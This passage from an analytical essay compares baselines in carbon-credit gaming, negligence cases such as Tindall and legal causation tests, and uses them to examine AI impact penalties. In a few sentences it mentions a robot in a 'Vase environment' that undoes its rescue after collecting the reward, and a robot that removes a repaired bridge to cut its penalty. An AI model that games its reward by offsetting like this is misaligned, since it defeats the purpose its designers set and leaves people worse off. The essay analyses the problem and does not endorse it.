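A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and has a cap of 3%. Credits sell for $10, and burning a tonne of HFC-23 costs $6,000, the UN's upper estimate. The factory's engineers could set the waste rate anywhere from 1.5% to 4%.

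| Waste rate | HFC-23 made and burned | Profit from credits with the cap | Profit from credits without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 tonnes | $16.7 million | $16.7 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| 4% | 400 tonnes | $32.7 million | $44.4 million |

A cleaner process would also yield more refrigerant, but another 150 tonnes would sell for only about $225,000. The cap removes any reason to go above 3%, but if the factory runs at 1.5%, it still loses half its credit income. If it would have run at 1.5% without the scheme, half its credits are for gas it made in order to burn. The factory creates a danger so that it can be rewarded for removing it, while the robot in the Vase environment undid its rescue after collecting the reward.

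### Just above the cap

In its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch drew on 163 monitoring reports from the factories. Between 2000 and 2004, many factories' waste rates had varied considerably from year to year. Once credits were available, most factories' rates held steady at their cap or slightly above it. One factory's rate started below its cap, then was above it in every later report.

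Two factories used up their output allowance early, and both had much lower waste rates while they could earn no credits. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* reports that one of them, in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1% over five months while making a normal amount of refrigerant. Its lowest historical rate was 1.64%. This is good evidence about those two factories because each is compared with itself, but the periods were short. The panel, which advised the scheme's board, noted that the waste rate also depends on how hard a factory runs and on the age of its catalyst. It added that factories have an ordinary reason to keep the rate low, because waste gas uses up fluorine. That makes the steady high rates harder to explain without the credits.

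The output cap produced a similar pattern. The panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the cap, six that produced more than the cap and two that produced less. Carbon Market Watch described one factory that made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its cap, shut down in April 2008, and started again on May 1, the first day of its next crediting year. Customer demand is unlikely to have followed that schedule.

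Factories may also have influenced the caps. Munnings and colleagues point out that the scheme became public in 2003, but officials used data through 2004 to set the caps. They cite evidence from Michael Wara, an environmental-law researcher, that factories raised their output or waste rates in the meantime.

They nevertheless doubt that the scheme increased emissions overall. The caps stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so a factory might burn a lot of gas without receiving credits for it. They compared the credits of 12 factories in China and Mexico with three forecasts of what those factories would have emitted from 2006 to 2013.

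| Forecast without the scheme | Credits with no real reduction | Reductions with no credit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 tonnes of HFC-23 | 3,507 | 7,977 too many credits |
| Modest growth until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 | almost none |
| Continued growth, no incinerators | 187 | 34,187 | 34,000 too few credits |

Munnings and colleagues think the middle row is the most likely, and conclude that the two errors roughly cancelled out. But that forecast relies on one expert's view of how much a single factory might grow. It also starts from each factory's 2002 emissions, so it leaves out the cleaner operation seen at the two factories that ran out of credits. It is plausible that the errors cancelled out, but the range in the table is too wide to confirm it. The EU and New Zealand had by then barred companies in their carbon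 markets from using these credits.

### What happened when Russia dropped the caps

The Kyoto Protocol had a second scheme, Joint Implementation, for projects in industrialised countries. Two Russian sites used it to earn credits for burning HFC-23 and waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even stronger greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss used project documents and monitoring reports from the four plants at these sites to compare the amounts of waste gas before and after the crediting rules changed. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises the results.

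Two of the three projects applied the CDM's caps in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 they dropped the caps and backdated the change to January 2010. In the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases jumped to levels the plants had never reported, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates rather than higher production. The third project, which covered SF₆ at a plant in Perm, never had caps. Waste SF₆ there rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

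Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued for periods without caps. Ordinary changes in production are unlikely to explain the rise in waste, because it occurred at several plants and for both gases, just when more waste began to earn more credits. The comparison also shows that the CDM's caps, despite their faults, had been limiting waste.

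Some of the increase may have existed only on paper. Russia's national inventory showed SF₆ emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. In some periods, they reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made. The projects' original documents stated that older incinerators had already destroyed part of the HFC-23, but the 2011 versions stated that they had destroyed none. Different auditing firms confirmed the two accounts. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers "can not prove the fraud" and could only point to the facts.

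The plants burned the waste gas, so the extra production did little direct damage. The damage came when buyers used the credits to emit more. A host country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, which should have made it careful about issuing them. But *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that Russia had far more allowances than it needed after the collapse of Soviet industry, so it lost nothing by cancelling some.

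### Forests that nobody was going to clear

A factory can measure the gas it burns, but owners of a forest project earn credits against a forecast of how much forest people would have cleared without the project. If the forecast is 300 hectares a year and people clear only 60, the owners earn credits for 240. They earn the same credits whether the project saved those 240 hectares or nobody had ever planned to clear them.

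*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 projects in six countries on three continents using synthetic control. For each project, this method builds a comparison from forest areas outside it, weighted so that their combined history resembles that of the project area before the project began. Later forest loss in the comparison areas is used to estimate what would have happened without the project. In the example, if the comparison areas lost the equivalent of 90 hectares a year, the project saved 30 hectares a year and only one credit in eight corresponds to a real reduction.

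West and colleagues found that most of the projects hadn't significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed. They attribute this to the gap between the forecasts and what happened in the comparison areas.

Verra, which runs the registry that lists many such projects, hosted a rebuttal within days. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) calls the conclusions "patently unreliable" and alleges several serious flaws in the method. It objects that West and colleagues analysed only 24 of the registry's 93 forest projects of this kind, though they claimed to analyse 26. The sample size is a reason for caution about the other 69 projects, but it doesn't make the forecasts for the 24 tested projects more credible.

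The choice of comparison areas matters more. If loggers were about to reach the project forest but not the comparison areas, synthetic control would underestimate what the project achieved, even if past clearing in the project forest and the comparison areas matched well. The areas need to face similar threats, and nobody can directly observe whether they do. But the method uses what actually happened to forests in the same years, including the effects of changes in crop prices or government that a forecast could easily have missed.

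If a developer can choose among several acceptable forecasts, and a higher one earns more, the forecasts will tend to be too high. A forecast that turns out too high still doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

### Three kinds of gaming

Munnings and colleagues use the economic terms moral hazard, for rules that give sellers a reason to inflate their emissions, and adverse selection, for rules that attract projects whose emissions would have been low anyway. Forest credits add a third problem, because a forest's owner can pick a higher forecast without changing their behaviour or choosing a different project.

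| Kind of gaming | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Changing real behaviour before or during measurement | A factory raises its waste rate while officials are collecting data | Using data from before the scheme became public |
| Choosing a favourable forecast | A forest developer picks the method that predicts the most clearing | Having someone else set the baseline |
| Choosing which projects to enter | An owner enrols the forest that nobody wants to clear | Counting a whole region, including land outside the projects |

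Setting baselines from earlier data would have reduced the refrigerant factories' credits. Munnings and colleagues projected forward from 2002 to estimate what the baselines would have been if the factories hadn't reacted to the scheme. In their middle forecast, these baselines cut the credits by about 12%, from the equivalent of 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23 to 36,412, and every remaining credit matched a real reduction. This estimate depends on the same uncertain growth forecast as before. Using an early date, like fixing an AI agent's safe default by contract, works because nobody can adjust the comparison after learning what it is worth. But old data go out of date, and the refrigerant rules could have applied waste rates from 2000–2004 until 2030 with no allowance for better technology.

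Having someone else set the baseline helps only if they don't benefit from a high one. Under Joint Implementation, host governments approved 97% of the credits without international oversight. According to Yeo, more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, which both had surplus allowances, raised serious concerns. In Germany, 97% of the credits rated well. Countries differ in other ways too, but Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that oversight by the host country alone isn't enough.

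A single baseline for a whole region means sellers no longer forecast their own, but it can worsen the problem of which projects join. Suppose five landowners clear 20 hectares a year each and another five clear 180 each, for an average of 100. If every owner receives a baseline of 100, the first five can join and sell credits for 80 hectares each without changing anything. The other five would have to cut their clearing nearly in half to earn any credits, so they probably stay out. The scheme then issues credits for 400 hectares although clearing hasn't changed. If the region had to count all ten owners together, its baseline and its actual clearing would both be 1,000 hectares, and it would have no credits to sell.

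Selection was less of a problem for the refrigerant factories, because every eligible factory joined. Munnings and colleagues considered whether two of the factories would have closed without the credits, and thought it unlikely.

### Lowering the baseline on purpose

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 successor to Kyoto, creates a new UN crediting scheme. Its baseline rules, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, took effect on May 16, 2025. A baseline may come from the best available technology, from a benchmark based on at most the top 20% of similar activities, or from actual or past emissions at the site. The rules encourage standard baselines to avoid the bias that comes from choosing a method for each project. So far, the rules cover only individual projects, not whole sectors.

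A baseline that uses past emissions has to come down before the first credit. If B is the past level, A is the project's expected emissions and u is the uncertainty as a fraction of B, the standard procedure gives a starting baseline of

the lower of B × (1 − u) and B − 0.1 × (B − A).

With B at 1,000 tonnes, A at 400 and an uncertainty of 5%, the two figures are 950 and 940. The project uses 940 and earns 540 credits instead of 600. (An official announcement in Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market* gave the example of a baseline 10% below business as usual, but the formula's minimum cut is 10% of the claimed reduction, which here is 6% of the baseline.) The cut must then grow every year by at least 1% of the first year's baseline emissions, with some exemptions for baselines based on the best technology or a benchmark.

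This formula reduces the gain from an inflated baseline but doesn't remove it. If the seller raises the past level from 1,000 to 1,200 tonnes, the starting baseline rises from 940 to 1,120, so the seller keeps 180 of the 200 false credits. A minimum cut of 10% would have made little difference in Russia, where at least 66% of the credits from the uncapped periods were excess.

Another rule may have a larger effect. Each year, a project must compare its lowered baseline with a cautious estimate of business as usual and use the lower one. If the estimate for the forest project came from the comparison areas, its baseline would fall from about 300 hectares to 90 or less. How well this works will depend on the detailed method for each type of project, which determines the figures officials update each year and those that stay fixed. Methods that use a control group must include statistical tests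 of how similar the group is to the project.

Carbon Market Watch (2025) complained shortly before the rules took effect that the draft didn't reflect everything countries had agreed. Even so, other programmes have begun to follow the same approach. Gold Standard's *Requirements for baseline determination in methodologies* (2025) includes a downward adjustment, and Global Carbon Council's *GCC 2.0 Draft Standard for setting baselines below Business As Usual* (2026) would require projects to set their baselines below a conservative estimate of business as usual.

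The refrigerant factories show how deep a cut has to be to change a seller's incentives. In late 2011, the CDM's board lowered the maximum creditable waste rate from 3% to 1%, though Carbon Market Watch had proposed 0.2%. The effects on the invented factory with 10,000 tonnes of output are as follows.

| Creditable waste rate | Profit from credits if the factory runs at 1.5% | Profit from credits if it runs at 3% | Credit income per extra tonne of refrigerant |
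|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $16.7 million | $33.3 million | up to $3,510 |
| 1% | $10.8 million | $9.9 million | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | $1.4 million | $0.5 million | $234 |

At 1%, the factory makes more money by keeping its waste low, because extra waste costs money to burn and earns no credits. But each extra tonne of refrigerant, up to the output cap, still earns about as much from credits as from its sale. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, objected on these grounds in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). At 0.2%, most of the incentive to make extra refrigerant disappears too, and the incinerator still pays for itself.

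Such a deep cut is possible only because burning HFC-23 is extremely cheap. If a project spends $8 to prevent each tonne of emissions and sells each credit for $10, losing even a quarter of its credits turns its profit into a loss, and an honest developer would abandon the project.

Governments eventually chose to regulate HFC-23. Since 2020, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required countries that joined the amendment to capture and destroy the gas, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Under Article 6.4, the business-as-usual estimate must assume that factories obey the law. Where the law requires factories to burn the gas, the baseline is therefore close to zero, even if some still vent it.

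## A police warning sign on an icy road: withdrawing one's own help

Carbon markets pay companies for help, measured against a baseline. In negligence cases, courts have to decide when people owe compensation for helping badly or for withdrawing their help.

*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (2019) begins with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. American law requires the driver to take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but requires nothing of a bystander who sees it coming. English law draws much the same line. Judges used to describe it as the difference between acts and omissions, but a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake is clearly responsible when the car rolls into another one, even though forgetting the handbrake is an omission. Judges now prefer to distinguish between making matters worse and failing to make them better. As a general rule, people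 owe strangers compensation only for making matters worse.

Whether someone has been made worse off depends on the baseline. In *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*, Steel (2019) imagines a donor whose regular payments fund a brain surgeon's operations. The donor misreads a newspaper article, wrongly concludes that the surgeon has been negligent, and cancels a payment that would have saved a patient's life. The patient is worse off than if the payments had continued, but no worse off than if the donor had never given anything. Steel thinks it very unlikely that the donor owes the patient a duty. A duty to keep giving would restrict the donor's freedom far more than a duty not to injure people.

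### Black ice on the A413

At about 4:30 on a March morning in 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid on black ice on the A413 in Buckinghamshire and rolled into a ditch. Kendall had spent ten years gritting roads and knew how dangerous the ice was. He waved at passing traffic, then rang the police to report the ice. Three officers arrived soon after five. They put a "police slow" sign on the northbound side, swept up debris, and asked for a gritter without saying that it was urgent. An ambulance took Kendall away. At 5:26 the officers left and took the sign with them. About twenty minutes later Carl Bird, driving north, lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

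A disciplinary tribunal found two of the officers guilty of misconduct and the third of gross misconduct. An inquest jury said they should have stayed until the gritters came. Tindall's widow sued, and the chief constable asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial, so the judges had to assume the facts she alleged were true.

In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024) gave the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment. They called the officers' inaction "a serious dereliction of their public duty", but dismissed the claim because the police owe compensation for negligence only where a private person would. A private person would not have been liable for driving past the ice.

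They wrote that the right comparison is with "what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing at ...". Taking the sign down made the road more dangerous than it had been a minute earlier, but there would have been no sign if the police had never come.

Courts had decided earlier cases the same way. In one, a public authority repaired a sea wall so inefficiently that the land behind it stayed flooded for 178 days, when careful work would have taken 14. The authority owed the landowners nothing, because the flood would have lasted at least as long without the repair. In another, a council had painted "slow" on the road before a sharp crest, and the word had since disappeared. The council had no duty to repaint the word, because the road was now as it had been before the council painted it.

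Firefighters in Hampshire, however, had to pay for turning off a building's sprinklers, after which the fire spread and destroyed the building. The sprinklers would have kept running if the firefighters had stayed away.

This baseline protects people who try to help but do it badly. A fire brigade is not liable if it never turns up, so the judges thought it illogical to make it pay damages for turning up and achieving nothing.

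### The driver who would have kept waving

The widow had a stronger argument about Kendall. He said that if the police had never come, he would have kept trying to stop cars and would have asked the fire crew to close the road or leave a vehicle there with its lights flashing. If so, the police visit left later drivers with less warning than they would have had without it.

Leggatt and Burrows accepted that displacing a rescuer is a way of making matters worse. They adopted a principle from a textbook by Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw. Under it, people must take reasonable steps to help somebody if they know, or ought to know, that the person needs help and that they have put off or prevented someone else from giving it. Anyone in Kendall's position would have expected the police to deal with the ice. It was enough that he stopped because they had come, even if they never ordered him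 away.

The claim failed because the police could not have been expected to know that Kendall had been warning drivers or meant to continue. He had told them about the ice but had not mentioned either fact. He had allegedly said he tried to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself.

The result could therefore have been different if Kendall had told an officer that he would stay and wave cars down until the gritter came, because the police would then have known that they were replacing him. The same would be true if the fire crew had said that they would otherwise close the road. The widow would also have had a much better case if the officers had caused the ice, or had assured Tindall that they would keep the road safe. The judges left open whether the police would have owed drivers a duty if they had taken control of the ice itself, for example by closing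 the road.

*Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a note on the case, argues that the judgment conflates two questions: whether the police made matters worse, and whether they could have foreseen it. The first depends on what would have happened without them. I think the note is right to separate the questions, because a baseline can answer only the first.

### Halfway to shore

The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, which summarise US case law and which courts can choose to follow. Section 324 of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, covers someone who takes charge of a helpless person with no duty to do so. Rescuers must take reasonable care while the person is in their charge, and if they stop, they must not leave the person worse off than before the rescue began. In *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*, Schwartz and Appel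 (2011) describe section 44 of the third Restatement's 2005 draft as nearly identical.

The rule about stopping uses the same baseline as *Tindall*. The rule about care during the rescue is stricter, because it doesn't require the rescuer to have increased the danger. A rescuer who carelessly lets go of a drowning swimmer could be liable even if the swimmer would have drowned anyway. The English appeal judge in the sprinkler case thought such a result would be "strange".

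Section 323 of the second Restatement covers help more generally. Under its commentary, volunteers may stop whenever they like, even on a whim or out of personal dislike. But they must take reasonable care in stopping if their help has increased the danger or led the other person to pass up other help.

The commentary leaves one case open. A rescuer throws a rope to a drowning man, pulls him halfway to shore, and then unreasonably abandons him. Nobody else could have saved the man, so he is no worse off than before, but a court might still hold the rescuer liable. Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, reports that American courts disagree about whether a careless volunteer must have made things worse to be liable. Waisman would require that, except when a rescuer who has taken charge in an emergency acts in bad faith.

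An Arizona court refused to go further in *Miller v. Arnal Corp* (O'Connor, 1981), a case about a ski resort. A storm had trapped two hikers, Clint Miller and Allison Clay, high on a mountain on New Year's Eve 1972. Their companions reached the resort the next afternoon, and a ski patroller began gathering volunteers and called the sheriff's rescue unit. The patroller wanted to go up by chairlift, but the resort's manager refused to start it, partly because of the wind and partly to keep the patrol available for the resort's own skiers. By the time the sheriff's party reached the hikers early the following morning, Clay had frozen to death. Miller lost all his toes and the fingers of his right hand.

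A jury found for the resort, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Nobody had given up another chance of rescue because of the ski patrol's plans, and those plans hadn't delayed the sheriff. The court declined to hold rescuers liable merely for stopping while the danger remained.

Miller also argued that the manager had prevented the patrol from helping him. The court answered that both worked for the same company, and a company can't interfere with itself. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the rescuers are one legal person or two. *Tindall* disapproved of an earlier ruling that had excused coastguards for sending a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area. Because the coastguard and the navy were separate legal persons, misdirecting the navy's helicopter could count as making matters worse. If the helicopter had been the coastguard's own, misdirecting it would only have been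 a failure to help.

### The sign and the vase

The judges didn't use the terms of impact penalties; I am applying them to the case myself. Suppose that once the police had gone, there was a 10% chance of a fatal crash before a gritter arrived.

| Comparison world | Chance of a fatal crash in it | Increase after the police leave |
|---|---|---|
| Police never came, nobody warned drivers | 10% | none |
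| Police never came, Kendall kept waving | 6% | 4 points |
| Police stayed, with their sign and lights | 2% | 8 points |

The first two rows use an inaction baseline that branches off before the police arrived. If we consider only the sign, removing it restores that baseline. The last row is closer to the stepwise baseline, which branches off at 5:26. If the officers had paused at that moment, they would have stayed at the roadside, so removing the sign and driving away counts as harm.

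Removing the sign is a form of offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on its belt. But the court counted only losses, so the officers were free to remove the sign or leave it. An impact penalty that used the same baseline but counted all changes would have given them a reason to remove it.

Steel looked for a baseline that would excuse the donor without excusing too much. Steel's preferred baseline matches the actual world until the moment of the careless conduct, then removes the defendant's body and resources from the scene. The defendant is generally liable only for damage that the victim wouldn't have suffered in that world. Steel rejected a baseline in which the defendant never existed, because somebody who once saved your life could then run you over without counting as making you worse off.

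This baseline falls between the inaction and stepwise baselines, and it does surprisingly well on the earlier examples. The sign belonged to the police, so it disappears from the comparison world, and removing it doesn't count as harm. The vase isn't the robot's, so it stays on the floor, and putting it back on the belt counts as harm. At the red light, if the car counts as the agent's, it disappears too, so hitting the pedestrian counts as harm and braking doesn't.

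Steel's baseline doesn't require the agent to close the front door before the wind breaks the vase inside, because the door would still be open if the agent were absent at that moment. American law covers such cases with a separate rule. According to Schwartz and Appel, section 39 of the third Restatement requires people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk to take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was blameless. A designer who used Steel's baseline would need a similar rule and would also have to specify which objects belong to the agent.

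### Reliance, displaced help and promises

The penalty formula has no separate term for any of the legal additions. It doesn't need one for displaced help if the model of the world includes other people and what they would do, because Kendall is then still waving in the inaction baseline. But the baseline has to start early enough. Kendall had left in the ambulance by 5:26, so a baseline starting then would leave out his warnings. Steel's baseline would leave them out too if we applied it only to the officers' departure.

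The law's requirement of foreseeability is harder to turn into a different baseline. An agent that predicts its own impact already ignores effects it doesn't foresee, but that would also excuse an agent with a carelessly built model of the world, whereas a court asks what the defendant ought to have known.

Cases of reliance often fit the inaction baseline too. In one English case, a woman having an asthma attack waited 40 minutes for an ambulance that call handlers kept saying was a few minutes away. With accurate information, she would have gone by car and reached hospital before she stopped breathing. She would probably have done the same if nobody had answered the phone, so the service left her worse off than if it had done nothing. A promise alone may not be enough. In the California Court of Appeal's *McHenry v. Asylum Entertainment Delaware, LLC* (2020), a fisherman with infected hands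 said that a television crew had promised him a helicopter. He had also asked the captain directly, and the captain alone chose to send for a faster boat. The court rejected the claim that the crew had worsened his position or led him to rely on them.

Reliance on the repaired footbridge causes trouble for a penalty that counts differences from the baseline. If the robot takes the bridge down after the bus route has closed, the penalty falls, but the children are worse off than before the repair. The law and the penalty use the same baseline but measure deviation from it differently, because the law looks at a person's position as a whole.

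Assumed responsibility does need another baseline. When people promise to protect someone, or take on a role that carries such a duty, such as doctor, the natural baseline is a world in which they do what they undertook to do. This resembles a safe default fixed by contract. A lifeguard who never turns up for work matches both the inaction baseline and the stepwise one, since a pause would also leave the lifeguard at home. Only a baseline with the lifeguard at the pool counts the absence as harm. The officers on the A413 had no contact with Tindall before he died, so they had made him no promise that could supply such a baseline.

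## Two fires, an injured worker and a closed business: counterfactuals in legal causation

In the case of the police sign, the judges asked what would have happened if the officers had done nothing. This is the but-for test, and it fails when two causes are each enough to do the damage. Suppose two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and burn down a cabin. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the damage, and the owner gets nothing.

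### Sparks from a locomotive

American courts met this problem early because sparks from steam locomotives started fires. In 1898 the Wisconsin Supreme Court excused a railway whose fire had merged with another of unknown origin. The Minnesota Supreme Court declined to follow that ruling in 1920, in a case brought by a landowner named Anderson. According to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S. P. & S. S. M. R. Co*, it approved an instruction that let the jury find causation if the railway's fire was a "material or substantial element" in the harm. This became known as the substantial-factor test. It gives a sensible answer for merged fires, but it doesn't specify how a jury should decide whether a fire was substantial.

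The Wisconsin Supreme Court returned to the question seven years later in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (Owen, 1927). Sparks from a locomotive had started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a fire of unknown origin was burning to the northwest. The two fires met 940 feet from the property and destroyed it together. The court held the railway liable for all the damage. Owen reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

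Owen allowed two possible exceptions. The railway might have escaped liability if lightning had started the northwest fire, or if a far larger fire, such as a forest fire, had engulfed the railway's own. But the railway would have had to prove one of these. The northwest fire was small and only a day old, and nothing suggested a natural origin.

Although the railway's conduct and the owner's loss are the same whatever started the other fire, the lightning exception makes more sense if the comparison is with a world in which nobody does anything wrong. In that world, the cabin would have survived if two careless campers had started the fires, but it would still have burned if lightning had started one of them. The reviews of ten coal mines went wrong in a similar way to the but-for test, because each review removed only one mine from the comparison and left the other nine in place.

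### A necessary element of a sufficient set

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles merged fires without asking what is substantial. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to earlier work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition X is a cause of a harm Y if there is some set N of conditions, all of which actually existed, such that

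N is sufficient for Y, but N without X is not.

For the first camper, N could contain the first fire, the dry grass between it and the cabin, a wind blowing towards the cabin, and the absence of anyone to put the fire out. These are enough to burn the cabin down. Without the first fire, the other conditions in N wouldn't be enough, so that fire is a cause. N doesn't have to include the second fire, even though it was also burning. By the same reasoning, the second fire is a cause too. The but-for test fails because it removes one fire from the whole world but leaves the other, which would still burn the cabin down.

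The test also covers causes that are too weak to do the harm alone. In one of Wright's examples, five people each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee, and it takes three drops to kill. No single drop is sufficient, and none is necessary, because the other four would still kill. But each drop is a necessary part of a set of three that is sufficient, so the test counts all five people as causes of the death.

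Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, thought Wright's test improved on the but-for test in some cases, but found a serious problem with cases of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. To adapt one of their examples, suppose Jones drinks tea containing a poison that kills within an hour, and ten minutes later somebody shoots him dead. The poison, the lack of an antidote and the laws of biology together guarantee that Jones will be dead within the hour. The poison is a necessary element of that set, so the test seems to count it as a cause of his death, although the bullet killed him first.

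The natural repair is to require the set to be causally sufficient, meaning that the process has to run all the way to the harm. Fumerton and Kress report that Wright told them he had this in mind. They object that it risks being circular, because we can't understand causal sufficiency unless we already know what causation is. But without some such restriction, the test would count things as causes that aren't. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are enough to determine the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall.

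Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, base the test on the "covering law" account of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which suggests a reply. General laws about how things work, learned from other cases, determine what is sufficient for what. One such law would be that this poison stops the heart of a person who is still alive when it takes effect. Jones wasn't, so the set of conditions that included the poison was never complete. Somebody still has to say which laws are causal, and Fumerton and Kress could raise their objection again there. But a toxicologist can tell a jury how a poison works without defining causation, so I think the objection weakens the test more as philosophy than as a guide for courts.

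Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly accept it once they learn of it, though he is not a neutral judge of this. Fumerton and Kress also point out that the test presupposes a deterministic world, in which some set of conditions guarantees the harm. If a chemical raises a worker's risk of cancer from 1% to 3%, it may be impossible to identify such a set.

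### What the victim had left to lose

Even if a defendant clearly caused a harm, a court still has to decide how much the defendant owes. That decision requires a baseline, because compensation depends on how well off the victim would otherwise have been.

Dillof (2014), in *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires*, discusses a teacher who dies in a crash caused by a careless taxi driver. The teacher had incurable brain cancer and would have had to stop work in six months. The driver caused the death but owes only six months of lost wages. In a more controversial example, a careless taxi driver causes a crash that permanently disables a healthy teacher on the way to a cruise. The ship then hits an iceberg and everyone on board drowns. Dillof takes the minority view that the sinking should reduce the damages. Under Dillof's proposed rule, an innocent threat, such as an iceberg or a disease, reduces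 what the defendant owes only if it would have led to the very same harm.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932). A 14-year-old boy was sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the floor of a public bridge where local boys had played for years. He leaned out, lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The company's wires over the bridge normally carried no current during the day, but this one was live, and the shock killed him.

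The company had to face a trial even though the boy was already falling, but as Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* explains, a jury had to consider what the fall would have done to him. If it would have killed him, the company had taken only a moment of life from him and would owe nothing except for any pain he felt from the shock. If it would have crippled him, the company would owe the value of the life he would have had with that injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would have earned $40,000 over a healthy lifetime and $10,000 if crippled. For the same electrocution, the company would then owe $40,000 in lost earnings if he would have recovered his balance, $10,000 if he would have survived the fall with serious injuries, and nothing if he would have died.

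The answer also depends on what the company should have done instead. Witnesses suggested moving the wires out of the boys' way. If the company had done that, the boy would have had nothing to grab and would probably have fallen. If it had instead left the wire where it was and insulated it properly, he might have held on and climbed back. Both alternatives remove the company's carelessness, but he does much better in the second.

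### A bad back and a shot leg

Two English cases about injured workers show how much the nature of the second event matters. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and the man had to take different work. Three years later, before his claim came to trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that the injured leg no longer existed, so it could no longer cause the man any loss. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the driver liable for the original disability as if the shooting had not happened.

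Suppose the first injury cost the man £2,000 a year, and the amputation raised his total loss to £3,000 a year. A court would make the robber pay only the extra £1,000 a year, because the man's leg was already damaged when the robber shot him. If the driver could stop paying on the day of the shooting, the man would be left £2,000 a year short, even though other people's wrongdoing caused his entire loss.

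*Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982) reached the opposite result. In 1973, the manager of a butcher's shop slipped at work because of his employer's fault, and the back injury halved his earning capacity. Before the trial, he developed an unrelated spinal disease, and by the end of 1976 he couldn't work at all. The House of Lords held that the employer owed nothing for the years after the disease would have stopped him working anyway. Courts routinely reduce awards for future earnings because anyone might fall ill, and here the court already knew that he had. If he had earned £10,000 a year and had 20 working years left, his employer would pay about £20,000 for the four years before the disease stopped him working, instead of £100,000 for all 20.

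The judges in *Jobling* criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but didn't overrule it. Lawyers usually reconcile the cases by saying that a later wrong doesn't reduce what the first wrongdoer owes, while a later illness does. Owen drew the same distinction between a fire somebody set and a fire started by lightning. If nobody had done anything wrong, the man in *Baker* would have two good legs, but the man in *Jobling* would still have a diseased spine.

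That comparison protects the victim of two wrongs from being left undercompensated, but it also has an awkward result. If a careless driver injures a man's leg and the man later loses it, the driver owes far more when the leg was lost to a robber's gunshot than when it was lost to an infection, even though the man is equally disabled either way. The difference makes sense only if damages are meant to settle who should bear the losses that wrongs cause, as well as to measure the harm the driver's carelessness did.

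### One case of COVID-19 within 25 miles

Many British businesses closed in March 2020 when the government told them to, and claimed on their business interruption insurance. The insurers refused to pay, partly on the grounds that the businesses would have closed anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, brought a test case for policyholders against eight insurers, using 21 sample policy wordings.

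A typical "disease clause" covered losses resulting from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that each person's illness was a separate occurrence, and that the clause covered only the effects of cases within that radius. The insurers argued that this defeated the claims, because the government had closed businesses in response to cases all over the country. Without the cases within 25 miles of a particular restaurant, the national lockdown would still have happened and the restaurant would still have closed.

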